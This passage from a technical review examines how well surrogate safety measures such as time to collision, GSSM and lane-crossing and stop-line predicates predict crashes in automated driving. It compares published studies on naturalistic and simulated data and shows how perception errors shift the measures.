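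*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published NAVSIM scores, both overall and by component, with Bench2Drive results for the eight methods that had complete data on both. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree exactly, was 0.90 for the overall score, although some methods still ranked differently on the two benchmarks. It was 0.83 for progress along the route and only 0.45 for avoiding at-fault collisions. With eight methods, a correlation as strong as 0.45 would arise by chance about one time in four.

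Bench2Drive's driving score penalises slow driving and running out of time as well as collisions, so a cautious program can rank high on NAVSIM and low on Bench2Drive without hitting anything. The low figure for collisions therefore does not mean that safety scores are worthless. To test a collision predicate, an analyst should compare its alarm rate with the collision rate alone.

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that parts of a score can saturate. If nearly every program scores close to 100 for avoiding collisions, small random differences determine the ranking. It recommends checking a claim both on recorded data and in a simulator with reactive traffic. Testing a predicate also requires scenes hard enough that the programs crash at different rates.

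## Evidence on front gaps and collisions

Measures of the front gap can separate most recorded crashes and near-crashes from calm driving, often two seconds or more in advance. It is much less clear how many false alarms they would raise in ordinary traffic. Most of the evidence comes from two American projects that installed recording equipment in ordinary drivers' cars. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study recorded about 2 million miles of driving in the early 2000s. SHRP 2, the source of the lane-keeping recordings described earlier, equipped more than 3,300 cars in six states between 2010 and 2013. Even these projects recorded few crashes, so researchers test mostly on near-crashes, in which someone avoided contact by braking or swerving hard.

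### Simple measures on 66 near-crashes

Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection*, compared three simple measures on 66 near-crashes from the 100-Car study, in 64 of which the other vehicle was directly ahead or behind. An alarm in the three seconds before the closest approach counted as correct, and an alarm in the first three seconds of the recording counted as false.

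| Measure | Best threshold | Near-crashes caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 4.2 s | 62 of 66 | 0 of 66 |
| Required deceleration | 0.45 m/s² | 61 of 66 | 5 of 66 |
| Gap divided by the follower's braking distance at 5.5 m/s² | 0.52 | 38 of 66 | 17 of 66 |

The third measure, which ignores the lead vehicle's speed, did far worse than the other two. The time gap also ignores that speed, which is a reason not to base an alarm on the time gap alone.

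The two good results depend on very lenient thresholds, which Jiao and colleagues chose using the same 66 events. The example car, 25 m behind a vehicle that is 6 m/s slower, has a time to collision just under 4.2 s and would trigger both alarms, although it needs to brake at only 0.7 m/s². The test could hardly reveal this weakness, because Jiao and colleagues left out every event with braking harder than 1.5 m/s² in the first three seconds.

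### Learning what spacing is normal

The same time to collision can mean danger on a motorway and routine braking near a junction. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025) therefore score a gap by how unusual it is for the situation, using what they call the generalised surrogate safety measure (GSSM). Their study, *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

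GSSM starts from a description of the situation, which includes the vehicles' sizes and speeds, their relative speed and heading, and the direction of the other vehicle. Some versions add weather, light, road surface and the motion of the past 2.5 seconds. A neural network turns this description into a distribution of the spacings that drivers normally keep in such a situation. The distribution is lognormal, so two numbers define it. If P is the probability that a normal spacing would be larger than the present one, the score is

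M = log₁₀(ln 0.5 / ln P).

The number 10ᴹ is how many similar encounters it would take for the present spacing to have an even chance of being the smallest. At the typical spacing, P is 0.5 and the score M is 0. If 99% of normal spacings are larger, the score is 1.84, which corresponds to 69 encounters. If 99.9% are larger, the score is 2.84. In one analysis, Jiao and colleagues set the threshold at 2.52, which flags spacings so small that only about one normal encounter in 480 would have a smaller one.

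The score depends on the far end of the distribution, where ordinary driving provides little data, so the assumed lognormal shape strongly affects it. A rare spacing can also be safe.

### The SHRP 2 test

Jiao and colleagues tested GSSM on 2,591 SHRP 2 events (110 crashes and 2,481 near-crashes). They counted an event as caught if an alarm lasted at least half a second in the danger period, which began at least 4.5 seconds before the impact or closest approach. They compared these events with 3,777 calm periods when the same cars were near other road users. With this mixture, random guessing would give an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.41.

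They compared GSSM with four existing measures that also work for sideways conflicts:

- two-dimensional time to collision, the smaller of the lengthwise and sideways times to collision;
- anticipated collision time, the shortest distance between two road users divided by the rate at which it shrinks;
- time advantage, the predicted time between two road users passing the same spot;
- the emergency index, which estimates how hard someone must brake or swerve.

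| Measure | Area, all events | Precision at 90% recall, all events | Median warning, all events | Area, rear-end events | Precision at 90% recall, rear-end events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSSM | 0.900 | 81.4% | 2.60 s | 0.858 | 93.0% |
| Emergency index | 0.842 | 53.9% | 2.26 s | 0.911 | 81.2% |
| Anticipated collision time | 0.824 | 79.5% | 2.78 s | 0.869 | 87.7% |
| Two-dimensional time to collision | 0.818 | 67.4% | 2.83 s | 0.869 | 90.6% |
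| Time advantage | 0.700 | 64.0% | 1.73 s | 0.726 | 74.9% |

The GSSM in the all-events columns was trained only on lane changes on German motorways, so its success on American crashes is impressive. The GSSM in the rear-end columns was trained on calm SHRP 2 driving and also took weather and recent motion as inputs.

The rear-end results matter most for the front gap, and GSSM's lead over older measures nearly disappears in them. Three of the older measures have a larger area under the curve than GSSM, and two-dimensional time to collision is only about two percentage points less precise than GSSM at 90% recall. GSSM helps more when vehicles cross or merge. Two-dimensional time to collision did not reach 80% recall on the 93 crossing and turning events.

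Jiao and colleagues' event selection probably raised all the scores. SHRP 2 does not record which road user a driver nearly hit, so they identified it by a vote among the measures under test. They dropped events without a clear winner, which removed almost half of the 4,875 candidates. An event that most measures failed to detect could therefore never count as a miss. The selection may also favour GSSM, because at least eight of the voting measures were versions of it and only four were older measures. The warning times are somewhat optimistic too, because they use the threshold that gave the best accuracy on the test events.

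### Learning from comparisons

GSSM's training data contains no crashes. In *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) turn the few recorded crashes into comparisons. They treat a moment just before impact as riskier than an earlier moment in the same event, and a moment from a crash or near-crash as riskier than one from calm driving. They also treat any moment as riskier if the gap shrinks or the closing speed rises and nothing else changes.

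A neural network gives each moment a risk score R, and training adjusts the scores to fit these comparisons. Under the model, moment A is riskier than moment B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(R_A − R_B)), so if A scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88%. Another term in the training loss pushes the scores at moments of impact toward a fixed high value.

Li and colleagues used 180 conflict sequences (crashes and near-crashes) and 129 safe ones from the 100-Car study, and always tested the network on events it had not seen. They then trained on all the 100-Car data and tested on SHRP 2 crashes, but not near-crashes. The warning times are averages at a threshold where at least 90% of alarms were correct.

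| Measure | Precision at 90% recall, 100-Car | Warning, 100-Car | Precision at 90% recall, SHRP 2 crashes | Warning, SHRP 2 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional time to collision | 65.4% | 3.29 s | 0% | 1.83 s |
| Time advantage | 98.1% | 2.94 s | 75.6% | 0.75 s |
| Emergency index | 97.3% | 3.45 s | 70.2% | 2.09 s |
| GSSM | 97.2% | 3.49 s | 93.7% | 2.63 s |
| Score learned from comparisons | 99.4% | 4.32 s | 93.7% | 5.96 s |

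The 65.4% for time to collision is probably misleading. On a single test set, it would mean false alarms on about two-thirds of the safe sequences. But Li and colleagues report that the measure raised false alarms on only about 20% of them, averaged over recalls from 90 to 100%. The measure probably never reached 90% recall in some test splits, which were then averaged in as zeros. The zero for SHRP 2 is consistent with this. At 80% recall on the 100-Car data, time to collision was 99.3% precise, as good as the others.

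On SHRP 2 crashes, the learned score was no more precise than GSSM at 90% recall, but it warned more than three seconds earlier. Some of that lead may come from how Li and colleagues measure warning time. They count from the first alarm in a sequence, so a score that is high from the first record is credited with the whole sequence as warning time. Training encourages such scores because it ranks any moment from a conflict, however early, above moments from calm driving. Jiao and colleagues count from the last change from safe to unsafe, which excludes early alarms that later stopped.

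### Precision on the road

Conflicts made up 58% of the sequences in the 100-Car test, so an alarm that was always on would have been right 58% of the time. Conflicts are far rarer in everyday driving. At 90% recall, the emergency index raised false alarms on about 3.5% of the safe sequences and the learned score on about 0.7%. If one sequence in a thousand were a conflict, only about 2.5% of the emergency index's alarms and about 11% of the learned score's would be correct. In the SHRP 2 test, GSSM falsely flagged about 14% of the calm periods, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct at the same conflict rate.

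Real traffic would probably be harder still, because both teams limited braking in their safe cases. Li and colleagues excluded safe sequences with a deceleration above 1.5 m/s², to avoid hidden hazards, and Jiao and colleagues excluded calm periods in which the other road user braked harder than that. Many ordinary stops exceed this limit, and they are where a gap measure is most likely to raise a false alarm. For example, the planned stop behind a queue described earlier, at a gentle 2 m/s², brings the time to collision down to 1.9 s, but Li and colleagues' safe sequences could not include it.

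A fairer test would run each measure over whole trips, including hard but harmless braking, and count false alarms per hour. None of these studies does this. They also do not test the time gap itself, the RSS distance or the front-gap collapse predicate.

### Near-crashes as substitutes for crashes

About 96% of the events in the SHRP 2 test of GSSM were near-crashes. A measure that missed all 110 crashes but caught every near-crash would still have a recall of 96%, so the headline result is almost no evidence of how well GSSM detects crashes alone.

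In SHRP 2, a near-crash is an event that required a rapid evasive manoeuvre to avoid a crash, so somebody noticed the danger and acted in time. Crashes may more often involve drivers who were looking away. If so, a measure could do well on near-crashes by detecting the reaction, such as a sudden change in relative speed, but fail when nobody reacts.

Jiao and colleagues argue that crashes and near-crashes start the same way. Two road users come too close, and they collide if they fail to evade each other. A warning has to come before the outcome is decided, so it should not matter how the event ends. The crash-only test by Li and colleagues supports this for GSSM, which kept 93.7% precision at 90% recall. The emergency index and time advantage did much worse in that test than on the 100-Car data, but they were also weak in the SHRP 2 test that consisted mostly of near-crashes. The change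 of dataset therefore explains their drop at least as well as the change from near-crashes to crashes.

The reply is weaker for unusual crashes. The GSSM test included only 6% of the crashes recorded in SHRP 2, against 36% of the near-crashes. Jiao and colleagues excluded cars hit from behind, because the radar faced forwards, and collisions with shapeless obstacles such as kerbs. The remaining crashes were the ones most like near-crashes.

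Near-crashes are a poorer substitute when the aim is to estimate how many crashes will happen, because no fixed ratio converts one count into the other. The 100-Car database has 760 near-crashes and 68 crashes, or 11 to 1. SHRP 2 has 6,953 near-crashes and 1,942 crashes, or 3.6 to 1. Part of the difference may come from how each project defined a crash, since SHRP 2 includes any measurable contact and even a single tyre leaving the road unintentionally.

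### Conflict counts and crash counts

Traffic engineers have long studied the link between conflicts and crashes by comparing places instead of single events. The Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) reports a test that compared conflict counts from simulated morning traffic at 83 intersections in British Columbia with the intersections' crash records. Later studies found significant correlations at intersections with traffic lights. But a simulated morning peak contains no night driving, and a correlation between raw counts may mostly reflect traffic volume.

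The Federal Highway Administration also had the same junctions modelled in four simulation programs. The table gives the number of conflicts in the morning peak hour at three of the junctions.

| Program | Junction 1 | Junction 2 | Junction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISSIM | 85 | 181 | 59 |
| AIMSUN | 271 | 997 | 128 |
| PARAMICS | 427 | 565 | 46 |
| TEXAS | 2,178 | 2,242 | 138 |

At the first junction, the highest count of simulated conflicts among the four programs is about 25 times the lowest, yet all four put the three junctions in the same order. Simulated conflicts may therefore help rank places, but a rate of crashes per conflict fitted with one program will not hold for another.

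Extreme value methods estimate crash frequency without crash records. An analyst collects the worst moment in each block of time in ordinary traffic, or all moments beyond a threshold, then fits a curve to them and extends it to the point of contact. For example, if 1,000 encounters a year have a shortest time to collision below 1 s, and the number falls tenfold with each further quarter of a second, then 100 are below 0.75 s, 10 below 0.5 s and 1 below 0.25 s. The estimate at zero is 0.1 a year, or one crash in ten years.

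The estimate is very sensitive to the shape of the curve. If the number fell eightfold instead of tenfold, the estimate would be 0.24 crashes a year, more than twice as many. In *PRISMA*, de Gelder, Adjenughwure and colleagues (2023) write that such estimates have predicted crash frequencies successfully, but that the method needs a lot of data and depends on the assumptions of the measure behind it. It also doesn't account for changes in driver behaviour, so an estimate from human traffic is of little use for a new driving program.

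### Simulated collisions

Simulation can produce as many collisions as a researcher wants, and the moment each became unavoidable is a standard that does not depend on the measure under test. Wang, Popp and Winner (2022) lacked such a standard in *Acceleration-Based Collision Criticality Metric for Holistic Online Safety Assessment in Automated Driving*. They report better precision and recall for their measure than for time to collision, but they judged 111 highway scenes by their own measure's threshold of 3.4 m/s², not by collisions. Their examples still show that time to collision can overstate danger. In one scene it fell to 0.09 s, although the driver could avoid the other vehicle by steering with an acceleration of no more than 0.82 m/s².

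In the 2023 conference paper *Safety Metrics Assessment Using Logged Vehicle Trajectory Data*, Yan, Feng and colleagues checked three measures against the moment a collision became unavoidable in three simulated scenes. The alarm thresholds were 1 s for time to collision, 8 m/s² for the measure based on the ego vehicle's best escape, and 1 s for NHTSA's worst-case measure.

| Scene | Time to collision | Best escape | Worst case |
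|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle overtakes, no crash | No alarm | No alarm | False alarm |
| Another car cuts in, crash | Missed | Missed | Alarm in time |
| Both cars move into the same lane, crash | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Time to collision overlooks a car that is still cutting in. The best-escape measure missed the same crash because it assumed the other car would hold its course, which left room to swerve. When both cars moved into the same lane, the car in front was faster, so time to collision was undefined.

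The worst-case measure failed there because it counts a collision only when the centres of two cars are less than 4 m apart. Two cars 5 m long, one directly behind the other, already overlap when their centres are 4.9 m apart. The same simplification helped cause the false alarm in the overtaking scene, because two cars 2 m wide can pass with a metre between them when their centres are only 3 m apart.

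The 50 crashes in the same team's larger simulation, described earlier, matched the mix of crash types in national statistics, but they all happened on a straight three-lane road and came from a method that makes the surrounding cars behave adversarially. Yan and colleagues add one real crash, at a roundabout in Ann Arbor, where a car failed to give way. The worst-case measure raised an alarm 0.7 s before the collision became unavoidable, and the best-escape measure did so 0.5 s before. Time to collision missed this crash because the other car came from the side.

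These results show which kinds of simulated collision each measure can anticipate, but not that a threshold chosen in simulation will work on real roads. The limited evidence on transfer is discouraging. When Li and colleagues trained their score only on conflicts simulated in MetaDrive, it raised false alarms on about 80% of the real safe sequences at recalls above 90%, compared with about 3% when trained on real events. Adding simulated conflicts to a small set of real ones helped, but with more real data the benefit was negligible. The simulated cars all followed one car-following formula, which makes them brake smoothly as the gap closes and does not model drivers looking away from the road.

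## Evidence on lane departures and stop lines

The evidence on lane departures and stop lines is thinner than the evidence on front gaps. Most of it consists of event counts, and few studies match individual alarms to later crashes. Many of the counted events are harmless.

### How many line crossings are harmless

Ali, Terranova and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Lane Keeping and Departure Scenarios Using Large-Scale Naturalistic Driving Data*, searched more than 36 million miles of everyday driving by over 3,800 people for moments when a car crossed a lane line or road edge. Excluding crashes and near-crashes, they found about 3 million lane changes and 0.3 million lane and road departures. They also give crash rates per million miles, which can be used to calculate the number of crashes for each type of crossing.

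| Type of crossing | Number found | Crashes per million miles | Crashes in 36 million miles | Crossings per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended lane change | 3 million | 0.7 | about 25 | about 120,000 |
| Unintended lane or road departure | 0.3 million | 3.5 | about 126 | about 2,400 |

Unintended departures were thus about 50 times as likely as lane changes to end in a crash. If a predicate raised an alarm at every crossing, about one alarm in 22,000 would be followed by a crash. Excluding lane changes would raise this to only about one in 2,400. The crash rates are lower bounds, so the true shares may be somewhat higher. However, the crash count again includes single-tyre departures, so serious harm is rarer than the crashes in the table.

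Crossing angle helps separate dangerous lane departures from harmless ones. Most harmless departures had crossing angles below 2 degrees, while crashes and near-crashes happened at larger angles and lower speeds. The example car would move sideways at 2.6 m/s at 10 degrees, compared with 0.52 m/s at 2 degrees, which further supports a threshold based on time rather than distance.

Loss of control preceded 22% of the road-departure crashes and 69% of the lane-departure crashes. A skidding car does not travel in the direction it points, so the formula v · sin ψ can give the wrong sideways speed. If a car slides sideways at 2 m/s while its heading matches the lane's, the formula gives a sideways speed of zero and an infinite time to line crossing. A program should take the sideways speed from the recorded velocity instead.

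Many departures also happen where lane rules do not apply. *Roadway Departure Events Using SHRP 2 NDS Data* (2024) analysed 28,937 driving events and found adverse driver behaviour in 82% of the departures on straight road segments and 93% of those at intersections. Drivers who sped, cut turns, took turns too widely or were intoxicated were overrepresented. NAVSIM's lane-keeping rule leaves out these bad turns.

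### Which lane-keeping measures track crashes

The SHRP 2 study published by the National Academies in 2013 compared three of its lane-keeping measures with crash records. Its chapter *Statistical Analysis* groups road segments by right-shoulder width and by whether they were curved or not, rural or urban, and freeway or not. Sixteen groups had enough data, with between 52 and 1,879 road-departure crashes each. If a measure is a good substitute for crashes, its events should be more frequent in the same groups as crashes are, and by the same factor.

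The chapter tests this for curves on rural non-freeway roads with shoulders 3 to 8 feet wide. The table converts the chapter's logarithmic results to ordinary ratios. In the last column, 1 means that crashes and the measure's events rise by the same factor on curves.

| Measure | Crash rate, curved against straight | Event rate, curved against straight | Crash ratio divided by event ratio (95% interval) |
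|---|---|---|---|
| Offset from the lane centre | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.46 (1.16 to 1.84) |
| Warnings from the car's lane-departure system | 2.7 | 3.0 | 0.92 (0.60 to 1.39) |
| Time to edge crossing | 2.7 | 3.1 | 0.90 (0.67 to 1.20) |

The crash figures differ between rows because the model estimates crash rates jointly with each measure. The offset fails the test because it understates the extra danger of curves. The other two measures pass, and the study ranks time to edge crossing as the best of the three. Both passing measures account for the car's sideways motion, whereas the offset threshold uses it only to exclude motion away from the line.

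Passing the test is weak evidence, though, because an imprecise measure has a wider interval and so passes more easily. The interval for the warnings would allow a mismatch of up to 40% in either direction. The test also makes only one comparison, between curved and straight roads, and it compares places rather than individual alarms.

The study also cannot show how much the distance to the road edge adds, because it did not test time to line crossing without information about the room beyond the line. Both successful measures contained some of that information, since the warning system already adapted to the free space beside the car.

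In principle, the shoulder should matter a great deal. If the example car drifted right instead of left, it would cross the line in 0.6 s in both cases below but reach the edge of the road at very different times.

| Shoulder width | Time to line crossing | Time to edge crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 feet (0.6 m) | 0.6 s | 1.8 s |
| 12 feet (3.7 m) | 0.6 s | 7.6 s |

A measure should use shoulder width as a distance, not as a sign of how safe the road is. In the SHRP 2 data, crashes were more frequent on roads with wider shoulders. The study attributes this to road type, since many urban streets have a kerb and no shoulder, and drivers run off them less often than off fast rural roads. Analysts also cannot rely on recorded widths. *Methodology for Extraction of Data Elements*, which describes recordings from the same trial of a road-departure warning system, reports that the shoulder width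 was entered as 5 m in every case, so researchers had to measure the real widths from video.

The later, much larger set of SHRP 2 recordings could support a stronger comparison. Hallmark, Oneyear and colleagues (2015), in *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data*, used them to study departures on rural two-lane curves.

### From leaving the lane to leaving the road

The SHRP 2 chapter *Extreme Value Analysis* estimates how often drivers leave the road on a 2.3-mile stretch of freeway near Ann Arbor, Michigan. It applies the extreme value method to the shortest time to edge crossing in each of 117 drives by 43 drivers. It estimates one road departure in about 2 million drives, or 12 a year at 65,755 vehicles a day. Police recorded 1.8 road-departure crashes a year there, about 15% of the estimated departures.

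This share is hundreds of times higher than the one in 2,400 for all unintended departures, which suggests reaching the road edge is a much stronger sign of a crash than crossing a line. But the share comes from extrapolating 117 observations to an event expected once in 2 million drives. It would be 7.5% if the true rate were one in 1 million drives and 30% if it were one in 4 million.

Andrew Tarko developed a different way to estimate rare outcomes. *Use of crash surrogates and exceedance statistics to estimate road safety* (Tarko, 2012) illustrates the approach with road departures. *Primer to Traffic Conflicts* (Tarko, 2019) applies a later version to near-departures in a driving simulator. A near-departure begins when the front right tyre comes within a set distance x₀ of the pavement edge, and ends when the driver steers back. The overrun x is how far the tyre gets past that threshold,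 so the car leaves the pavement when x reaches x₀.

The method assumes that overruns follow a Lomax distribution, in which the chance of an overrun longer than x is

(1 + x/x₀)^(−k).

The chance that a near-departure becomes a departure is 2^(−k), found by setting x equal to x₀. With n near-departures and no departures, the standard estimate of k is n divided by the sum of ln(1 + x/x₀) over the near-departures.

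Suppose the threshold is 0.5 m and a driver has four near-departures, with overruns of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 m. The logarithms add up to 1.08, so k is 3.7 and each near-departure had about an 8% chance of ending off the pavement. The expected number of departures across the four is 0.3, although none occurred. Four events are too few for a usable estimate, and the result also depends on the assumed distribution.

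In Tarko's example, one driver drove a simulated 27-mile road ten times. The method gave 0.029 expected departures in 270 miles, or one every 9,310 miles. The estimate levelled off as the threshold became smaller, as the theory predicts. This supports the method's consistency. It does not show that the estimate is accurate, because the driver would need about 345 runs for a single expected departure. Tarko (2022) finds two ways of estimating k comparable, but on numerically simulated data.

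The freeway estimate works out to one departure per 4.6 million miles, about 1/500 of the rate in the simulator. The freeway has 12-foot shoulders and the simulated road has a 2-foot outside shoulder, which should explain part of the difference. The rest could come from the simulator, the single driver or the statistics, but these causes can't be separated with the available data.

Near-crashes can substitute for crashes in the data, but lane departures also have fewer of them per crash than front-gap collapses do. McLaughlin, Hankey and colleagues examined 28 run-off-road crashes and 94 run-off-road near-crashes from the 100-Car study, or about 3 near-crashes per crash, compared with 11 in the database as a whole. A likely reason is that only one driver can prevent a run-off-road crash, while either driver can prevent a collision between two cars.

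Even an early alarm may not help if an object stands close to the road. *Categorizing Road Departure Residual Crashes for a Simulated Lane-Keep-Assist (LKA) System* classifies the crashes that remained when researchers added simulated steering assistance to real road-departure cases. In some, the object was very close to the point of departure, and in others the car left the road at a large angle. If a pole stands 1 m beyond the line, the example car reaches it 1.9 s after crossing at its present angle, but in only 0.4 s at 10 degrees.

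Few simulator studies directly test lane predicates against later crashes. Svärd, Markkula and colleagues (2023), in *Using naturalistic and driving simulator data to model driver responses*, model how drivers recover from unintentional lane departures. These tests need such a model because whether a drifting car leaves the road depends on when and how sharply the driver steers back.

### Predicting who will run the line

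Studies of stop lines usually try to predict violations rather than crashes. Aoude, Desaraju and colleagues (2012), in *Driver Behavior Classification at Intersections and Validation on Large Naturalistic Data Set*, trained programs to predict whether approaching drivers will comply. Their data, which Desaraju (2011) also used, came from an intersection study in Christiansburg, Virginia. The study was part of CICAS-V, a US Department of Transportation project to warn drivers who are about to run a red light or a stop sign.

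Aoude and colleagues used two kinds of classifier. A support vector machine finds the boundary that best separates compliant from violating approaches, using measures taken from each approach. A hidden Markov model represents an approach as a sequence of unobserved states that produce the recorded motion. They trained one such model on compliant drivers and another on violators, and classified each new approach by which model made it more probable. Both classifiers did better than traditional rules, including those based on time to the line and required deceleration.

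The running example shows why time to the line is a poor rule. If the car brakes at 2.8 m/s² from 40 m and stops exactly at the line, its time to the line drops below 2 s at 22.5 m, so a 2 s threshold flags a driver who is stopping correctly. Required deceleration avoids this error because it stays constant throughout the stop.

Warning early enough is harder. In the earlier example, with a 1 s response and braking at 4 m/s², the warning has to come 43 m from the line. A compliant driver who brakes at an ordinary 3 m/s² starts only at 37.5 m. At 43 m, that driver and a violator may have the same speed and position, so no rule based on the car's motion can separate them. If the system assumes emergency braking at 6 m/s², it can wait until 34 m, when the compliant driver has already begun to brake. This reduces false alarms but requires a harder stop.

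Once drivers start to brake, the speed they are likely to have at the line becomes informative. Klingelschmitt (2014) calls this the anticipated velocity at the stop line and found it a very strong indicator of what a driver intends. The test covered approaches to seven intersections and distinguished four intentions instead of two. One simple way to compute such a speed is to assume that the present deceleration b continues over the remaining distance d:

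speed at the line = √(v² − 2bd).

A car travelling at 15 m/s, 40 m from the stop line, would reach the line at 8 m/s if it were braking at 2 m/s², and would stop there if it were braking at 2.8 m/s². The required deceleration is 2.8 m/s² in both cases, because it does not depend on how hard the car is already braking. A program can use the required deceleration to judge how urgent the situation is, and the anticipated speed at the line to judge whether the driver is responding.

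*HERMES*, published in July 2026, predicts conflicts at signalised intersections instead of violations. Its neural network represents vehicles and pedestrians as connected points and processes eight video frames at a time. On recordings from one intersection, it caught 95.7% of the conflict sequences at a false-alarm rate of 5%, compared with 81.0% for the strongest competing network. At a second intersection, without further training, it caught 91.5%.

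The researchers labeled these conflicts by applying limits on time to collision and distance to the same vehicle and pedestrian paths that the network receives. None of the conflicts is a recorded crash. Because the network's inputs include distance, relative speed and required deceleration, it can partly reconstruct the labels by arithmetic. The result shows that a network can reproduce a conflict rule well and also do so at a similar junction, but not that the flagged sequences lead to collisions or that anyone in them ran a red light.

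As in the front-gap tests, precision would be far lower in ordinary traffic. The test data contain about 4.3 safe sequences for each conflict, and roughly 82% of alarms are correct. If one sequence in a thousand were a conflict, only about 2% of alarms would be correct.

### From violation to collision

The share of red-light and stop-sign violations that end in a crash is not well established. Crash records omit violations that end harmlessly, and most sets of recorded violations are too small or cover too little time to include crashes. Salah and colleagues note that risky patterns at a junction, such as aggressive right turns on red, can persist for years before they cause enough crashes to appear in crash statistics.

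The share of stop-line violations that end in a collision depends on how busy the crossing road is and whether drivers react. Suppose cars on the crossing road arrive at random, one every ten seconds on average, and both they and the violator drive at 15 m/s. Each car occupies the area where the paths cross for 0.45 s, so the violator collides with any car that arrives up to 0.45 s before or after it. If nobody reacts, the chance that a crossing car arrives in that 0.9 s window is about 8.5%. With one crossing car a minute, it is 1.5%. Braking or swerving would lower both figures.

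The risk of running a red light depends as much on when the car crosses as on the traffic. A car that crosses half a second after the light turns red usually clears the junction before the crossing traffic starts to move, while one that crosses ten seconds into the red may meet cars at full speed. Each counts as one violation under the rules in the previous sections, so a log should also record how long the light had been red.

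In his 2019 slides, Tarko warns about estimating right-angle crashes from close encounters. Observers measured post-encroachment times for eight hours at each of 12 signalised intersections in and around Lafayette, Indiana. The estimated numbers of crashes correlated with the reported ones but were about 20 times too high. At one congested junction, removing three very short times changed the result considerably. The cameras did not cover the approaches, so the observers could not see who had braked. A driver who deliberately passes close behind another car also produces a short time, even though nothing has gone wrong that could have led to a crash. Such estimates may help rank junctions, but they cannot give a crash rate per violation.

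A simulator could measure the share directly by having a car run the light at different moments and in different amounts of crossing traffic. Such tests are also few. The CARLA test of the SRP monitor, described earlier, counts red-light and stop-sign violations as separate outcomes and does not report how many led to a collision. The result of any such test would also depend on how the simulated drivers on the crossing road react.

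### Incidents under driver assistance

On public roads, the best-known cases involve Tesla's driver assistance, which still requires human supervision. In October 2025 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of 2.88 million cars with the "Full Self-Driving" system, after reports that cars had run red lights or driven against the direction of traffic. The agency was reviewing 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injured people, according to a Xinhua dispatch in Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, a car using the system entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle. In September 2026 Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) still described the cars as under investigation.

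The 58 reports include 14 crashes (24%), but this is not the share of violations that end in a crash, because people are far more likely to report a crash than a car that rolled through an empty junction on red.

Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that a Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man. Tesla's data confirm that driver assistance was on. To test a stop-line predicate on such a crash, an investigator would need the car's speed, braking and distance to the line over the last few seconds before impact, along with the path of the other road user.

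## What measuring without perception leaves out

A good result on true states shows that a driving program makes sound decisions when it is given the exact positions and speeds of everything around it. A real car has to estimate these from cameras, radar or lidar (a laser scanner). Errors in the estimates can lead the program to make dangerous decisions, and a test that supplies the true state leaves those errors out.

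### How state errors move the measures

Suppose the example car's sensors can misjudge the front gap by 1 m and the lead vehicle's speed by 1 m/s. The true time to collision is 25/6, or 4.2 s. If the gap appears 1 m shorter and the lead vehicle 1 m/s slower, the car computes 24/7, or 3.4 s. If both errors go the other way, it computes 26/5, or 5.2 s. Most of the spread comes from the speed error, since the gap error alone moves the result only between 4.0 and 4.3 s.

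| Measure | True value | Value with errors | Assumed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time gap | 1.67 s | 1.60 to 1.73 s | 1 m in the gap |
| Time to collision | 4.2 s | 3.4 to 5.2 s | 1 m in the gap, 1 m/s in the lead speed |
| Required deceleration behind the lead vehicle | 0.72 m/s² | 0.48 to 1.02 m/s² | The same |
| Clearance to the lane line | 0.32 m | 0.02 to 0.62 m | 0.3 m sideways |
| Time to line crossing | 0.6 s | Almost 0 to 1.2 s | The same |
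| Required deceleration, stop line 40 m ahead | 2.8 m/s² | 2.7 to 2.9 m/s² | 1 m in the distance |

The lane measures are the most sensitive to perception errors. A sideways error of 0.3 m is nearly as large as the clearance, so a warning set to start one second before the crossing could be either on or off. The braking needed at a stop line hardly changes, but misreading the light switches the predicate on or off, as wrong signal labels do in logs.

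An error changes a yes-or-no result only when the true value is near the threshold. One second into the braking example, the true time to collision is 1.7 s, but the same two errors can put the estimate anywhere from 1.45 to 2.0 s, so a predicate with a threshold of 1.5 s could be true or false.

Pham Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, measured how often a change in perception affects a decision. They ran an object detector at low and high resolution and passed its output to a simple rule that keeps speed, decelerates or brakes hard. On 3,376 nuScenes frames, the higher resolution changed the rule's penalty score in 273. Across their datasets and driving programs, 34 to 62% of the changes that affected the score made it worse. In one frame, the higher resolution detected a bus that the lower one had missed but wrongly placed it in the car's path, so the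 rule braked hard unnecessarily.

Missing a vehicle can be worse than misplacing it, because the gap measures can't be computed for a vehicle that wasn't detected. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, find where a missed object would matter by inserting a hypothetical object into the scene and checking whether the planned action changes. They use this to choose which parts of an image to process at high resolution, but the same check works on state data. For the example car with a limit of 5 m/s², a missed stationary object on its path matters if it is within 22.5 m of the bumper. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) grades each perception error by the effort a car would need to avoid a collision.

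### Replacing true objects with detected ones

The most direct test of what perception adds is to run the same planner on true objects and then on detected ones. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) did this with two planners and three detectors, in 16-second simulated drives built from a real recording. The detectors came from other vehicles, so the study also tested versions adapted to the new cameras. The table gives the share of drives with an at-fault collision.

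| Objects given to the planner | PDM-Closed | Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|
| True objects | 6.9% | 29.5% |
| Output of the three detectors as released | 17.0 to 25.8% | 26.9 to 38.3% |
| Output of the three detectors after adaptation | 12.7 to 15.2% | 25.8 to 27.3% |

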